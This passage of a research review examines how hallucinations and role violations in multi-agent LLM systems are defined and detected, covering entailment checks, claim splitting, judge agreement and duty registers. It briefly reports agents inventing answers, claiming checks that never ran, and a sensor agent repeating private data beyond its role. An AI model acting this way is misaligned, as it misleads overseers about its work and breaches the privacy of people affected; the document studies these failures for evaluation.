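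GPT-5.5 recognised the limit in 86.9% of cases but declined only 45.2% of the questions. All six models broke limits they had recognised more often than limits they had missed. Han and colleagues then looked at 519 cases in which GPT-5.5 had recognised that something lay outside the character's world but still broke role by picking the factually correct answer. When it played a character who *would* know the answer, it was right again in 510 of those cases.

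The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem, since a model in a real conversation could change the subject or ask what the strange word meant. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) let models reply freely and gave them input containing knowledge their characters shouldn't have. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character, played by a model that can read Spanish, what the mechanics said.

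To rule out lucky guesses, Zhang paired each of 480 scenes with one that differed only in the hidden fact. The score was the share of replies that mentioned the scene's own hidden fact minus the share that mentioned the paired scene's. Eleven open-weight models scored 66.7 percentage points when the scene listed only the languages the character knew. Out of character, ten of the eleven could say in at least 87% of scenes that the character wouldn't understand the speech.

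Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked anything in the main tests, but small changes in format could cause leaks. In one test, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed. The dependable solution was to give the model only the parts of the scene that the character could perceive.

The same solution would suit maintenance agents, and it exposes a gap in the formula. Badave and colleagues treat all earlier observations as available to every agent. If the work-order agent retrieves a note about a technician's sick leave and the sensor agent repeats it, the claim passes the evidence test even if the sensor agent had no business knowing it. A checker could catch this by giving each role its own part of the evidence set:

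exceeds(c, r) ≡ (Eₜ supports c) ∧ (Eₜ(r) does not support c)

Here c is a claim, r is a role, Eₜ(r) is the evidence that the role may see, and ∧ means "and". In another test, based on Zhang's twins, an engineer could change the note, run the agents again and see whether the sensor agent's answer changes.

It's doubtful whether the sensor agent's remark should count as a hallucination, though. A model that talks about the Second World War while playing Shakespeare gives a false picture of him, so even Liu and colleagues could call that a hallucination if the reference world includes what Shakespeare knew. The sensor agent isn't portraying anyone, and its remark is a breach of privacy made worse by being accurate.

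When an agent invents an answer, the ordinary evidence test is enough to identify the hallucination, without any description of the agent's role. In a MIRAGE-Bench example, an agent asks a colleague called Sarah to approve the deletion of some repositories. She asks a question that the agent has no information about, and it answers "1-2 weeks".

### When the written role is silent

Zhang's scenes also show that a role can be incomplete without being wrong. The role lists only the languages a character knows, so readers who infer that the character can't follow Spanish are assuming that the list is complete. When Zhang added an explicit flag that the character hadn't understood the speech, which a careful reader could have worked out from the list, the open-weight models' score fell by 21.6 points.

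Agent descriptions have the same weakness. "Retrieves sensor data" covers the sensor agent's normal work, but if the readings are all zero, the agent might add, "The chiller was probably off." This could be a helpful description of the data or a diagnosis outside the agent's role. Whoever wrote the role probably didn't consider this case, and they couldn't have listed every remark an agent might make. A broader word such as "analysis" would only make other cases unclear.

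The result then depends on how the checker treats actions the role doesn't mention. If the role has to entail whatever the agent does, these actions are scope errors. If the agent only has to satisfy the role, they are acceptable unless the role forbids them. Badave and colleagues' definition includes both standards, so it doesn't settle which one applies.

Neither default works well in every case. A sensor agent that noticed signs of a fire would break the stricter rule by warning anyone. Under the more lenient rule, it could order spare parts if nobody had thought to forbid it. A reasonable compromise is to be strict about tools, which are few enough to list and can do damage, and lenient about remarks. If a case is still unclear, reviewers could give a third verdict, similar to "neutral", and send the question to whoever is responsible for the role description.

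### Two meanings of "scope"

Badave and colleagues' formal definition of a scope error is based on the agent's mandate, while the definition in their judge's prompt is based on the user's question, so an error under one may not be an error under the other. The sensor agent's correct forecast for Chiller 9 is a scope error under the formal definition because forecasting is outside the agent's mandate. It isn't one under the prompt, because it answers the user's question about the right machine. If the user asks about Chiller 6 and the sensor agent downloads data for Chiller 9, this is a scope error under the prompt because the target has changed, but not under the formal definition, since downloading data is the agent's job.

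Rewording the prompt to match the formal definition wouldn't be enough, because the judge doesn't receive any role descriptions. The human reviewers were told to check that the chosen agent suited each operation, which is closer to the definition.

Surprisingly, the judge and the reviewers still agreed better on scope errors than on any other type. Perhaps many of the runs had scope errors under both definitions, or perhaps the reviewers often used the word in the judge's sense. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right, but the reviewers also wrote a short reason for each judgment, and someone could sort the scope errors by those reasons. Until then, it would be unwise to treat the number of scope errors as the number of times an agent did another agent's job.

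### Duties that a program can check

Adding a role field to the prompt would help only if the roles were precise enough to check. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), designers register each agent's duties in advance as tests that a program can run. The system is designed to determine who is responsible when a group of agents causes harm. It doesn't define hallucination, but its duties are a good model for making roles checkable.

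A registered duty may depend only on the agent's own messages, the inputs it received and any required messages it failed to send. It can't depend on the correct answer or on another agent's accusation. In one experiment, three agents solve a school maths problem and a fourth combines their answers. Each solver has a duty to give the final answer it reached in its working, and the fourth agent has a duty to apply the declared rule for combining answers.

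Suppose that rule is a majority vote and the solvers answer 12, 12 and 15. The combining agent must report 12. If it reports 15, it has breached its duty, even if 15 is the right answer. A program can detect the breach without solving the problem.

The analysis also gives omissions their own entries. If an agent is responsible for halting a robot before a worker enters its area but never sends the command, the analysis lists the missing command as a possible cause of an accident. A checker who looked only for bad statements or actions could find nothing wrong, because every command the agent sent might have been correct.

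Du and Chen report separately which duties applied, which ones an agent breached, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted. An agent can therefore breach a duty without contributing to the outcome, or contribute to an accident while following every rule. Badave and colleagues' yes-or-no label can't record these distinctions.

For the earlier forecast request, "Run the gap check before the forecasting tool" is easy to register because a program only has to compare the order of two tool calls. "Don't say that a check took place unless the record contains one" is harder because a program must recognise such statements in ordinary prose. It would be easier if agents had to cite the tool result behind each statement. Du and Chen already require every message to cite the messages it acts on. "Only the forecasting agent may forecast" is easy to enforce for tools,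 but the sensor agent could still write "Energy use will probably rise next week" without calling a tool.

A register of duties may not cover every case, but an agent can't breach a duty that nobody has registered, so gaps lead to missed errors rather than false accusations. The choice of duties still matters a great deal. When Du and Chen kept the causes of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding on whether an agent was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that any verdict should include the standard used to reach it.

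Du and Chen also prove a limit on what such duties can catch. No test based only on the record can flag every harmful wrong answer without ever flagging an agent that followed its duties. If a solver follows all its duties but makes an honest mistake that leads to a harmful result, the test would have to both flag it and pass it. Their evidence comes from maths problems and a simulated factory. The register would also miss anything that agents communicated outside the recorded channel.

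A designer could also register a duty to report only values that the agent's inputs support. An invented temperature would then breach a duty, as would the sensor agent's unauthorised forecast if the register reserved forecasting for another agent. Hallucination would be one way of breaking a role, whereas Badave and colleagues treat breaking a role as one kind of hallucination. A correct forecast by the wrong agent could then be a breach without being a hallucination.

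## How is entailment checked, and where does each step fail?

A duty to report only supported values does no good unless someone can tell which values have support. A person can do that for one short record, but a plant that receives hundreds of agents' reports a day needs an automatic check. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes a typical one with four steps:

1. A language model splits the output into claims.
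2. A search finds the passage of evidence most similar to each claim.
3. An NLI model estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim.
4. A formula combines these probabilities into one score for the whole output.

Mistakes in one step carry into later steps. If the first step drops the date from a claim, the NLI model can classify the shortened claim correctly, but its label can still be wrong for the original sentence.

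### The definition behind the scores

Automatic checks mostly test for loose rather than strict entailment, which means they depend on what ordinary readers would accept. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined the loose sense for a competition between computer programs, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). By their definition, a text entails a claim if one can infer the claim from the text, as people would typically interpret both.

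Annotators for one entailment dataset were told to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. One of the texts reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the claim is that he died in 1993. He could have been badly wounded and died the following year, but the dataset counts the claim as entailed.

The word "can" makes this definition too broad. Korman and colleagues point out that a confused reader can infer from "Tom is from Paris" that Tom is from Italy. Under the later standard wording, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* takes from a 2006 paper, a text entails what a typical reader *would* infer is most likely true. This is too narrow in one respect, because it excludes inferences that readers wouldn't think to draw. If Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath, he presumably has no morbid fear of bathing,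 but hardly anyone would conclude this unprompted. The standard wording is also too broad, because it admits conclusions that are only probable. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, readers will infer that he most likely lost, although the text doesn't establish who won.

Korman and colleagues' own definition, based on what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, gives better answers in both cases. It suits a checker because agents often say things that a reader of the evidence wouldn't have thought of. If a tool reports water at 7°C, an agent can justifiably say that the water wasn't frozen.

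*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reports that some critics thought "entailment" was the wrong name for the task, which they argued had strayed too far from what linguists mean by the word. The survey cites a 2006 paper by Christopher Manning for this objection and notes that Zaenen and colleagues had preferred a different term in 2005.

Implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without strictly saying it, causes some of the trouble. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, and Korman and colleagues count that inference as a textual entailment, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived. The strict reading seems safer for tool output, because a program may print "Most readings normal" even when all of them are, whereas a person who writes "most" has probably chosen it over "all".

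People also disagree about particular cases. Two judges agreed on only about 80% of Dagan and colleagues' pairs (kappa 0.6). The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them removed another 13% of the original pairs because they seemed controversial. Three research groups later labelled some or all of the remaining pairs and agreed with the official labels on 91% to 96% of them. That suggests a fairly clear concept, but about a third of the pairs had already been removed, mostly ones people found hard, and a checker working on real outputs has to judge such cases too.

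Readers sometimes disagree about entailment because they know different things. A chemist who reads that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most other people can't, because they don't know that both names refer to the same compound. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment relative to a group of readers. Whoever builds a checker for maintenance reports has to decide whether it should accept any inference a technician would make, or only those that the office manager who asked the question would make.

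### Splitting the output into claims

Extracting a claim from its sentence can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an existing tool, splits this sentence into several claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that counts the overseas departments would contradict that claim but not the original sentence. Another tool, VeriScore, keeps the sentence whole, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim false, including the population figure.

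Liu, Thoma and Rettinger keep the core statement and attach the date and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The checker reads the parts together but marks each one separately, so if only the year is wrong, two of the three parts still count as right. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, this method's scores were closer on average to human scores than those of two older tools, RefChecker and VeriScore, whichever of five language models was used. The gain was small, though. With Qwen3.5-397B, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.082, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore.

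Missing context can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but a checker that searched the web might find him opposing the regulation of AI or health care and mark the claim false.

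To find out how often this matters, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, checked both versions and compared the verdicts. The claims came from applying four extraction methods to Microsoft Copilot's answers. For each method, between 11.5% and 13.5% of the claims got a different verdict with the added context. Some of these changes may be due to the web search, which ran separately for each version and could return different pages.

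The claim-extraction method Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can see what the software added. If a sentence has two possible readings and the surrounding text doesn't show which is right, Claimify extracts no claims from it. This avoids testing a possible misreading, but it also leaves the whole sentence unchecked. For a maintenance report, it would be safer to have a person check such a sentence.

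Splitters also hallucinate claims and omit details. About one in nine claims extracted by DnD, an older method, was not supported by the source text. VeriScore's error rate was only 0.8%, but its claims covered just 56.1% of the checkable details in the answers. Claimify had an error rate of 1.0% and coverage of 87.6%. Coverage matters because a false detail that appears in no claim can't raise the hallucination score.

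A splitter can also turn a hypothetical into an assertion. From "If the pump had failed, the water would have warmed up", it might wrongly extract "The pump failed". Similarly, dropping the "may" from "The bearing may be worn" turns a possibility into a definite claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating all content as checkable can unfairly penalise a model for its examples and hypotheticals.

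Splitting a sentence can also remove the link between two statements. Suppose an agent writes that the water flow dropped because a valve stuck. One tool result confirms the drop and another confirms the stuck valve, but nothing shows that the valve caused the drop. If the splitter cuts the sentence at "because", both halves pass and nobody checks the causal claim. TriQua allows a cause to be a qualifier, which keeps it attached to the statement it explains.

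It may be best to check short outputs whole instead of splitting them into parts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested this on short but complex claims that came with their evidence. With Qwen3.5-397B, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for their own method, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller Qwen model, the whole-claim check scored about four points higher than their method. Splitting made the check too strict, because one rejected part was enough to reject the claim. These results don't cover long reports, where a reader couldn't tell from a single verdict which sentence to correct. A reasonable compromise is to check a long report sentence by sentence and give the checker the surrounding text.

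### Choosing the evidence

Cherif's check compares each claim with a single passage. This works if the evidence states the claim in one place. But "Chiller 6 used more power this week than last week" needs a tool result for each week, and neither result alone entails the claim. The check will mark the claim as unsupported however good the NLI model is.

Truncating long evidence causes even more trouble. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested a small NLI model on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained hallucinations. They first gave the model only the opening 800 characters of each source document, which typically had about 3,500. Its AUC was 0.567, where guessing gives 0.5. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the AUC to 0.629, but raising it to 3,200 reduced the AUC to 0.577 because the text was then longer than the model was configured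 to handle.

They then cut each document into 800-character chunks, compared every summary sentence with every chunk, and scored each sentence by its highest entailment probability. With the same model, the AUC rose to 0.683, but this took about twenty times as many comparisons. This is a real improvement, but the check is still far from reliable. The hallucinations were also synthetic, because the benchmark's makers had asked ChatGPT to write them.

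Chunking helps the checker find a supporting passage it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't help with the comparison of two weeks, because the model still receives one chunk at a time. For that, the checker has to give the model several passages together. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger retrieved ten passages for each claim in their test on biographies. If an agent's run is short, a current language model can take the whole record as input, so nobody has to choose passages.

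Choosing evidence by similarity may also turn up a passage about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson take a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, the architect of the president's immigration policies. A splitter might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the claim would pass even though the page is about a different man. In maintenance, a reading from Chiller 9 could similarly be used to support a claim about Chiller 6. To prevent this, the checker can filter the evidence by machine and date before it looks for similar wording.

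Because the check takes the highest score over all chunks, it also passes a claim that only one chunk supports, whatever the others contain. Suppose a log records on Monday that a technician replaced the pump on Chiller 6, and on Tuesday that Monday's entry was wrong and the pump belonged to Chiller 7. A claim about Chiller 6's new pump would pass because of Monday's entry. Korman and colleagues give a more everyday example of the same effect, in which "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, unless the sentence before it reports that he has forgotten to set his alarm again.

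Faujdar and Kadvani adapted their method from an earlier one, SummaC, which subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, but they used entailment alone. Subtracting contradiction helps a little, but Monday's entry still scores highest if each chunk is scored separately. A better check would search separately for passages that contradict the claim and give the model any later entry about the same machine.

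### Scoring each claim

An NLI model takes a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.90 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Cherif's check uses only the entailment probability, so a neutral claim counts against the output as heavily as a contradicted one.

Short answers often fail the entailment check even when they are correct. In Faujdar and Kadvani's tests on question answering, the NLI model flagged correct answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" and "two", which contain too little to confirm, but passed the false but fluent sentence "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". The remedy for short answers is to combine the question and the answer into a full statement before scoring. Dagan and colleagues' annotators did this by hand in 2005, turning the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a candidate answer into "Ariel Sharon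 is Israel's Prime Minister".

Background knowledge is harder to supply because people hardly notice using it. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) gives the example of inferring from "a river floods" that the river overflows its banks. An NLI model may have learned this from its training data, but it's unlikely to have learned what a particular plant calls its sensors. The plant's engineers can list those names once in a glossary that the checker adds to every passage. The glossary should contain only general facts, so that it can't by itself support a claim about a particular machine.

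An ordinary program is better for checking arithmetic. If the evidence is "48.2°F" and the claim is "9°C", a few lines of code can convert the figure exactly, whereas an NLI model can only estimate how plausible the pair is. The same goes for averages, dates and comparisons. A language model can still identify which numbers in the sentence need checking.

Negation reverses a claim's meaning but barely changes its wording, so a method based on word overlap can hardly tell "The alarm did not sound" from "The alarm sounded". NLI models should do better because they learn from contradictions as well as entailments, but that isn't guaranteed. A quick test is to score the claim and its negation against the same passage. If both get a high probability of entailment, at least one score is wrong.

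Most NLI models are trained on captions, news and encyclopedia sentences, so tool output such as a table, an error code or an empty reply is an unfamiliar premise. A program can first turn each tool call and its reply into a plain sentence. For the Chiller 6 run, that sentence might be "The anomaly detection tool ran on Chiller 6's condenser water flow and returned nothing." The NLI model then has a fair chance of correctly labelling "Anomalies were detected" as not entailed.

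The main alternative to an NLI model is an LLM judge. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the two on 80 extracted claims that they had labelled. The verdicts of an NLI model from 2020 differed from their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. GPT-4o, with a prompt they had written for the task, differed on five. The sample is small and both models are old, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that the judge could use the question and the surrounding sentences to work out what a claim referred to.

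A judge that can supply the missing fact that Paris is in France can also supply facts that should have come from the evidence, so it may pass a claim that is true but unsupported. Its verdicts can also depend heavily on the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues found that rewording the criterion changed GPT-5.4's verdicts on hundreds of answers. One precaution is to make the judge quote the words in the record that support each claim. A program can then confirm that the quotation is in the record, but not that it supports the claim.

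Small LLM judges may be of little use. Cherif ran every method on a single free graphics card and tested each on answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The LLM judge gave nearly the same score to every answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Combining the scores

If P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ are the entailment probabilities of an output's n claims, Cherif's hallucination score is one minus their mean:

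s = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ n

A hallucination score near 0 should mean that the evidence supports the output. But suppose nine of a report's ten claims score 0.98 and the tenth, which is plainly false, scores 0.02. The mean is 0.884, so the hallucination score is only 0.116. A second report whose ten claims each score 0.85 gets a worse hallucination score, 0.15, although none of its claims looks false.

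The simplest alternative is to use the lowest probability in place of the mean. The table shows the hallucination scores under both rules.

| Report | One minus the mean | One minus the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine claims at 0.98, one at 0.02 | 0.116 | 0.98 |
| Ten claims at 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The minimum rule fits a yes-or-no definition of hallucination much better, since one unsupported claim is enough for a response to count as a hallucination. The mean instead estimates the share of claims that are supported, and it depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about California's plastic bag ban could be split until one of the claims is "California exists". Each trivial claim like this pulls the mean towards 1 and makes a false claim harder to detect.

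The minimum has the opposite weakness, because a single scoring mistake can sink a good report. Faujdar and Kadvani tried both rules in their test on summaries:

| Rule | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.683 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Minimum | 0.633 | 0.588 | 0.648 |

This result is a little surprising, because the hallucinated summaries were mostly accurate with small factual changes, and the minimum should work best on summaries like that. Presumably the NLI model gave low scores to so many supported sentences that the lowest score in a summary was often a mistake. The minimum did get the better F1, but flagging every summary would have scored about 0.67, higher than either rule.

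Whether to score a report by the mean or the minimum of its claim scores depends on how accurate those scores are. The minimum is the right choice if they are accurate. If they are noisy, the mean ranks reports more usefully, though a report near the top may still contain invented claims. One practical way to get more accurate scores is to use the NLI model, which takes little compute, only to find the two or three lowest-scoring claims in each report, then have a strong judge or a person check those against the full record.

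In Cherif's own results, the AUC of the complete NLI check ranged from 0.333 to 0.773, depending on which small model wrote the answers and which questions it was answering. An AUC below 0.5 means that correct answers tended to get worse scores than hallucinated ones. Neither extreme is strong evidence, because each figure comes from only 50 answers. Both extremes came from the science questions, where 93% of all answers were hallucinated, so the check had only three or four correct answers per model to distinguish from the rest.

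### Entailment in both directions

So far we have only considered whether the evidence entails the claim. If two texts entail each other, they have the same meaning, at least for the reader in question. "The pump on Chiller 6 broke down" and "Chiller 6's pump failed" entail each other. "A technician replaced the pump on Chiller 6" entails "Someone worked on Chiller 6", but the second doesn't entail the first, so their meanings differ.

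The two-way test, which requires entailment in both directions, suits translation and paraphrase, where the output should neither add anything nor leave anything out. *Maha Bhaashya at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Bhamidipati, Malladi et al., 2024) used it to detect hallucinations in both. On paraphrases, it was 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than requiring entailment in one direction, across all four NLI models tried. The test would be unsuitable for summaries and agents' reports, which are supposed to leave things out.

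Two-way entailment is also the basis of semantic entropy, a way to detect hallucination without any evidence. Cherif attributes the method to Kuhn and colleagues and sets it out as follows. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. An NLI model then puts answers that entail each other into the same group. If K is the number of answers and group k contains |Cₖ| of them, its share is pₖ = |Cₖ| ÷ K. The semantic entropy is

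H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₘ log pₘ)

where m is the number of groups. Dividing by log K puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone asks a model five times which month a technician last replaced the pump. Three answers give May in different words, one gives June and one gives August. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is about 0.95. Dividing by log 5 (about 1.61) gives a score of 0.59. The score would be 0 if all five answers gave May and 1 if each gave a different month.

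Grouping by meaning stops differences in wording from counting as uncertainty. But the method measures only how consistent the model's answers are with each other. If the maintenance log gives no date and the model outputs "May" five times, the score is 0 even though the answer is unsupported. The summarising agent in the Chiller 6 run might also have reported anomalies every time, since the same empty reply would have led it to the same mistake.

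Cherif found a case of this in answers from the four small models, where semantic entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones. Cherif attributes this to small models' tendency to repeat a common misconception when they are wrong and to phrase correct answers in various ways. Cherif therefore reversed the scores before comparing methods. But the reversed scores for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUC of only 0.307 on the science questions, so the original direction would have worked better for that model. This may be chance, because the science set had so few correct answers, but a detector is unreliable if its direction depends on the model.

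Grouping can also separate answers that agree on the point in question. "May" and "May, after a leak" don't entail each other, because only one mentions a leak, so the extra detail can raise the entropy. Korman and colleagues also show that loose entailment isn't transitive. Each step of a long proof may obviously follow from the one before, although no ordinary reader could infer the conclusion from the first line. So answer A may match B, and B may match C, without A matching C, and the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers.

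Semantic entropy may still be useful for a chatbot that answers from memory and has no evidence to compare its answers with. When an agent has tool results, it is better to check its answers against them.

### Translating the evidence into logic

Another approach uses proof instead of probabilities. A program translates the evidence and the claim into formulas, and a theorem prover tries to derive the claim from the evidence. If it succeeds, anyone can check the proof line by line. Five systems in the 2005 competition used logic provers. Most entries in the competition scored between 50% and 60% on a test in which guessing gets 50%. Dagan and colleagues noted that some of the best results came from fairly naive word-based methods. A simple program that used only word overlap got 56.8%.

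The prover is seldom the part that goes wrong. It derives exactly what follows from the formulas it receives, so everything depends on the translation. Metropolitansky and Larson's example of an ambiguous sentence shows the difficulty: "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that AI advanced both things at both companies:

energy(A) ∧ agriculture(A) ∧ energy(B) ∧ agriculture(B)

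Or it could mean that it advanced one thing at each:

energy(A) ∧ agriculture(B)

Suppose an agent claims that AI advanced sustainable agriculture at Company A. The prover will derive this claim from the first formula but not from the second. Both results are logically correct, but one of them doesn't match what the writer meant. A person who sees only the word "proved" can't tell whether that result is the wrong one. A careful system should at least show its formulas in plain language and report when two translations give different results.

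A prover also needs its background knowledge spelled out. To get from Algerians in Paris to Algerians in France, it needs a formula stating that Paris is in France. If such a fact is missing, the prover rejects a claim that any reader would accept. Korman and colleagues mention one system from the 2005 competition that took its geography from the CIA's factbook. Dictionaries are another possible source. The analysis that used the flooded river looked at definitions from the dictionary database WordNet, but it had to assume a complete and correct translation of them into logic, which didn't exist.

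In other cases it accepts too much. It derives remote consequences that no reader could have seen, and a classical prover can derive anything from contradictory evidence. It also takes every sentence literally, so it would conclude that Bill is responsible.

These objections matter much less when the evidence is structured data. Sensor readings, timestamps and the order of tool calls already have a precise form, so only the claim needs translating. To check "The supply water stayed below 8°C all week", a program can compare every reading with 8°C. Someone still has to decide whether "all week" includes the hours when the chiller was off.

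## How consistently can people and models apply the definition?

Badave and colleagues asked people and an LLM judge to label the same agent runs, and trained three smaller detectors on the human labels. The judge and the people usually agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination, but less often on which kind it was. Further calculations from the published figures make both results look weaker.

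### Labelling the runs

Trajel contains 225 trajectories, or runs, from giving 42 questions to six model configurations. Five configurations have 41 or 42 usable runs each, but Model_16 has only 15. The LLM judge labelled each run, and then a graduate student or researcher spent 8 to 12 minutes recording whether the run contained a hallucination, which types, where the hallucination started and why. The judge found hallucinations in 178 of the 225 runs (79.1%). The human reviewers found them in 153 (68.3%) of the 224 runs that have a complete human yes-or-no label.

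Badave and colleagues call the human review blind, but each run came as a PDF that included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. A reviewer who glanced at the verdict may have been more inclined to agree with it, so the published agreement could be too high. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, used a stricter procedure. Three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and each expert had exactly the information that the judge had.

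Only one person seems to have labelled each Trajel run, too. At 8 to 12 minutes each, 225 reviews would take 30 to 45 hours, close to the reported total of about 37 to 50 hours. A second review of every run would have roughly doubled the time. So the kappa of 0.456 that Badave and colleagues call "inter-annotator agreement" measures how well the judge agrees with people. How well people agree with each other about these runs is unknown.

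### Flagging nearly everything

The judge's F1 of 0.855 is only slightly better than the 0.812 from flagging every run. The gap varies a lot between models. In this table, the human rates and the judge's F1 are published figures, and the rest are calculated from those and the judge's published precision and recall.

| Model | Runs | Human rate | Judge's rate | Clean runs the judge flagged | Judge's F1 | F1 from flagging every run |
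|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_6 | 42 | 52.4% | 64.3% | 6 of 20 | 0.857 | 0.688 |
| Model_19 | 42 | 64.3% | 88.1% | 11 of 15 | 0.812 | 0.783 |
| Model_7 | 41 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 7 of 13 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| Model_12 | 42 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 5 of 12 | 0.871 | 0.833 |
| Model_16 | 15 | 80.0% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Model_17 | 42 | 81.0% | 83.3% | 4 of 8 | 0.899 | 0.895 |

The judge is clearly useful only for Model_6. A high F1 in these results mostly means that the model being judged hallucinated a lot. The judge's highest F1, for Model_17, is almost exactly what it would get by flagging every run, and it did flag every run for Model_16.

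The judge's labels would also mislead someone choosing between models. Model_19 hallucinated less than every model except Model_6 according to the human labels, but the judge's labels made it the second worst of the six.

The judge caught 26 of Model_19's 27 hallucinated runs, but its precision was low because it also flagged 11 of the 15 runs in which the reviewers had found no hallucination. Badave and colleagues suggest that the model's many scope errors confused the judge, since the content of such errors may be correct. But scope errors can't explain those 11 flags unless the reviewers missed scope errors in those runs.

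*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that recall can mislead when a judge flags freely. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply therefore saw nothing different from the clean runs, but it still had a recall of 34% to 76% on these faults because it flagged clean runs at the same rate.

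Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero in this case. Trajel has no matched pairs, but a cruder subtraction is possible. The judge flagged 92.2% of hallucinated runs and 50.7% of clean ones, a difference of 41.5 percentage points. This difference is well above zero, so the judge can partly distinguish hallucinated runs from clean ones, but it is much less impressive than the 92.2% recall.

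Better instructions might help. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those four types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But faults inserted into a scripted support desk are probably easier to spot than faults that occur naturally in a maintenance run.

### Agreement on types

The reviewers could give a run more than one error label, and they assigned 247 labels in all. Procedural errors make up 38.5% of the labels but appear in 62% of the hallucinated runs, because many runs have several labels. They most often appeared alongside factual errors (27 runs) or scope errors (26 runs).

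| Type | Human labels | Share of human labels | Judge's labels | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 95 | 38.5% | 104 | 78 | 80.9% | 0.613 |
| Factual | 65 | 26.3% | 74 | 50 | 82.7% | 0.595 |
| Scope | 49 | 19.8% | 42 | 33 | 88.9% | 0.656 |
| Logical | 21 | 8.5% | 10 | 4 | 89.8% | 0.211 |
| Referential | 17 | 6.9% | 10 | 3 | 90.7% | 0.176 |

Referential errors have the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 204 of 225 runs, but in 201 of those, both found no referential error. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both raters seldom use a label. The judge found three of the 17 runs that reviewers labelled referential.

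A kappa based on so few cases is also imprecise. If the judge had moved three of its seven mistaken referential labels to runs where the reviewers had used that label, kappa would have risen from 0.176 to 0.412. Agreement is probably worse on referential errors than on scope errors, but it is hard to tell by how much.

The judge and the reviewer both flagged 141 runs, and they chose exactly the same set of types in 82 of them (58.2%). In many of the other 59, their choices partly overlapped. The average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of types both chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.746. For example, if a reviewer chose procedural and factual and the judge chose only procedural, the similarity would be 0.5. Badave and colleagues also report that the two disagreed about type or location in 32 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 59 runs where their types differed.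 The smaller number may come from a separate field in which reviewers recorded whether they agreed with the judge, and they may have counted partial matches as agreement.

### Why were scope errors easier?

Agreement was highest for scope errors, which Badave and colleagues rank as needing the most context to detect, with factual errors needing the least. If needing more context made a type more difficult, agreement should have been lowest for scope errors.

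They still conclude that the results fit their ordering. To do so, they group scope and procedural errors with factual errors as types "requiring only local evidence", which contradicts the ordering they give elsewhere in the paper.

A better explanation may be that some errors are easier to see than others. The record names the agent at every step, so a forecast from the sensor agent stands out to anyone who knows the agents' jobs. Noticing a reference to a test that never took place requires searching the record for the test and not finding it. The judge's prompt also defines scope and referential errors differently from the paper's formal definitions, so the judge's labels may not mean quite the same thing as the reviewers'.

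The types also overlap. "As the vibration test showed, the motor is sound" refers to a result that doesn't exist, so it is referential. It also implies that someone completed a test that isn't in the record, so it is procedural too. If a reviewer chose the first label and the judge chose the second, they would count as disagreeing on both labels even though they had found the same error. Their required free-text reasons would show how often this happened.

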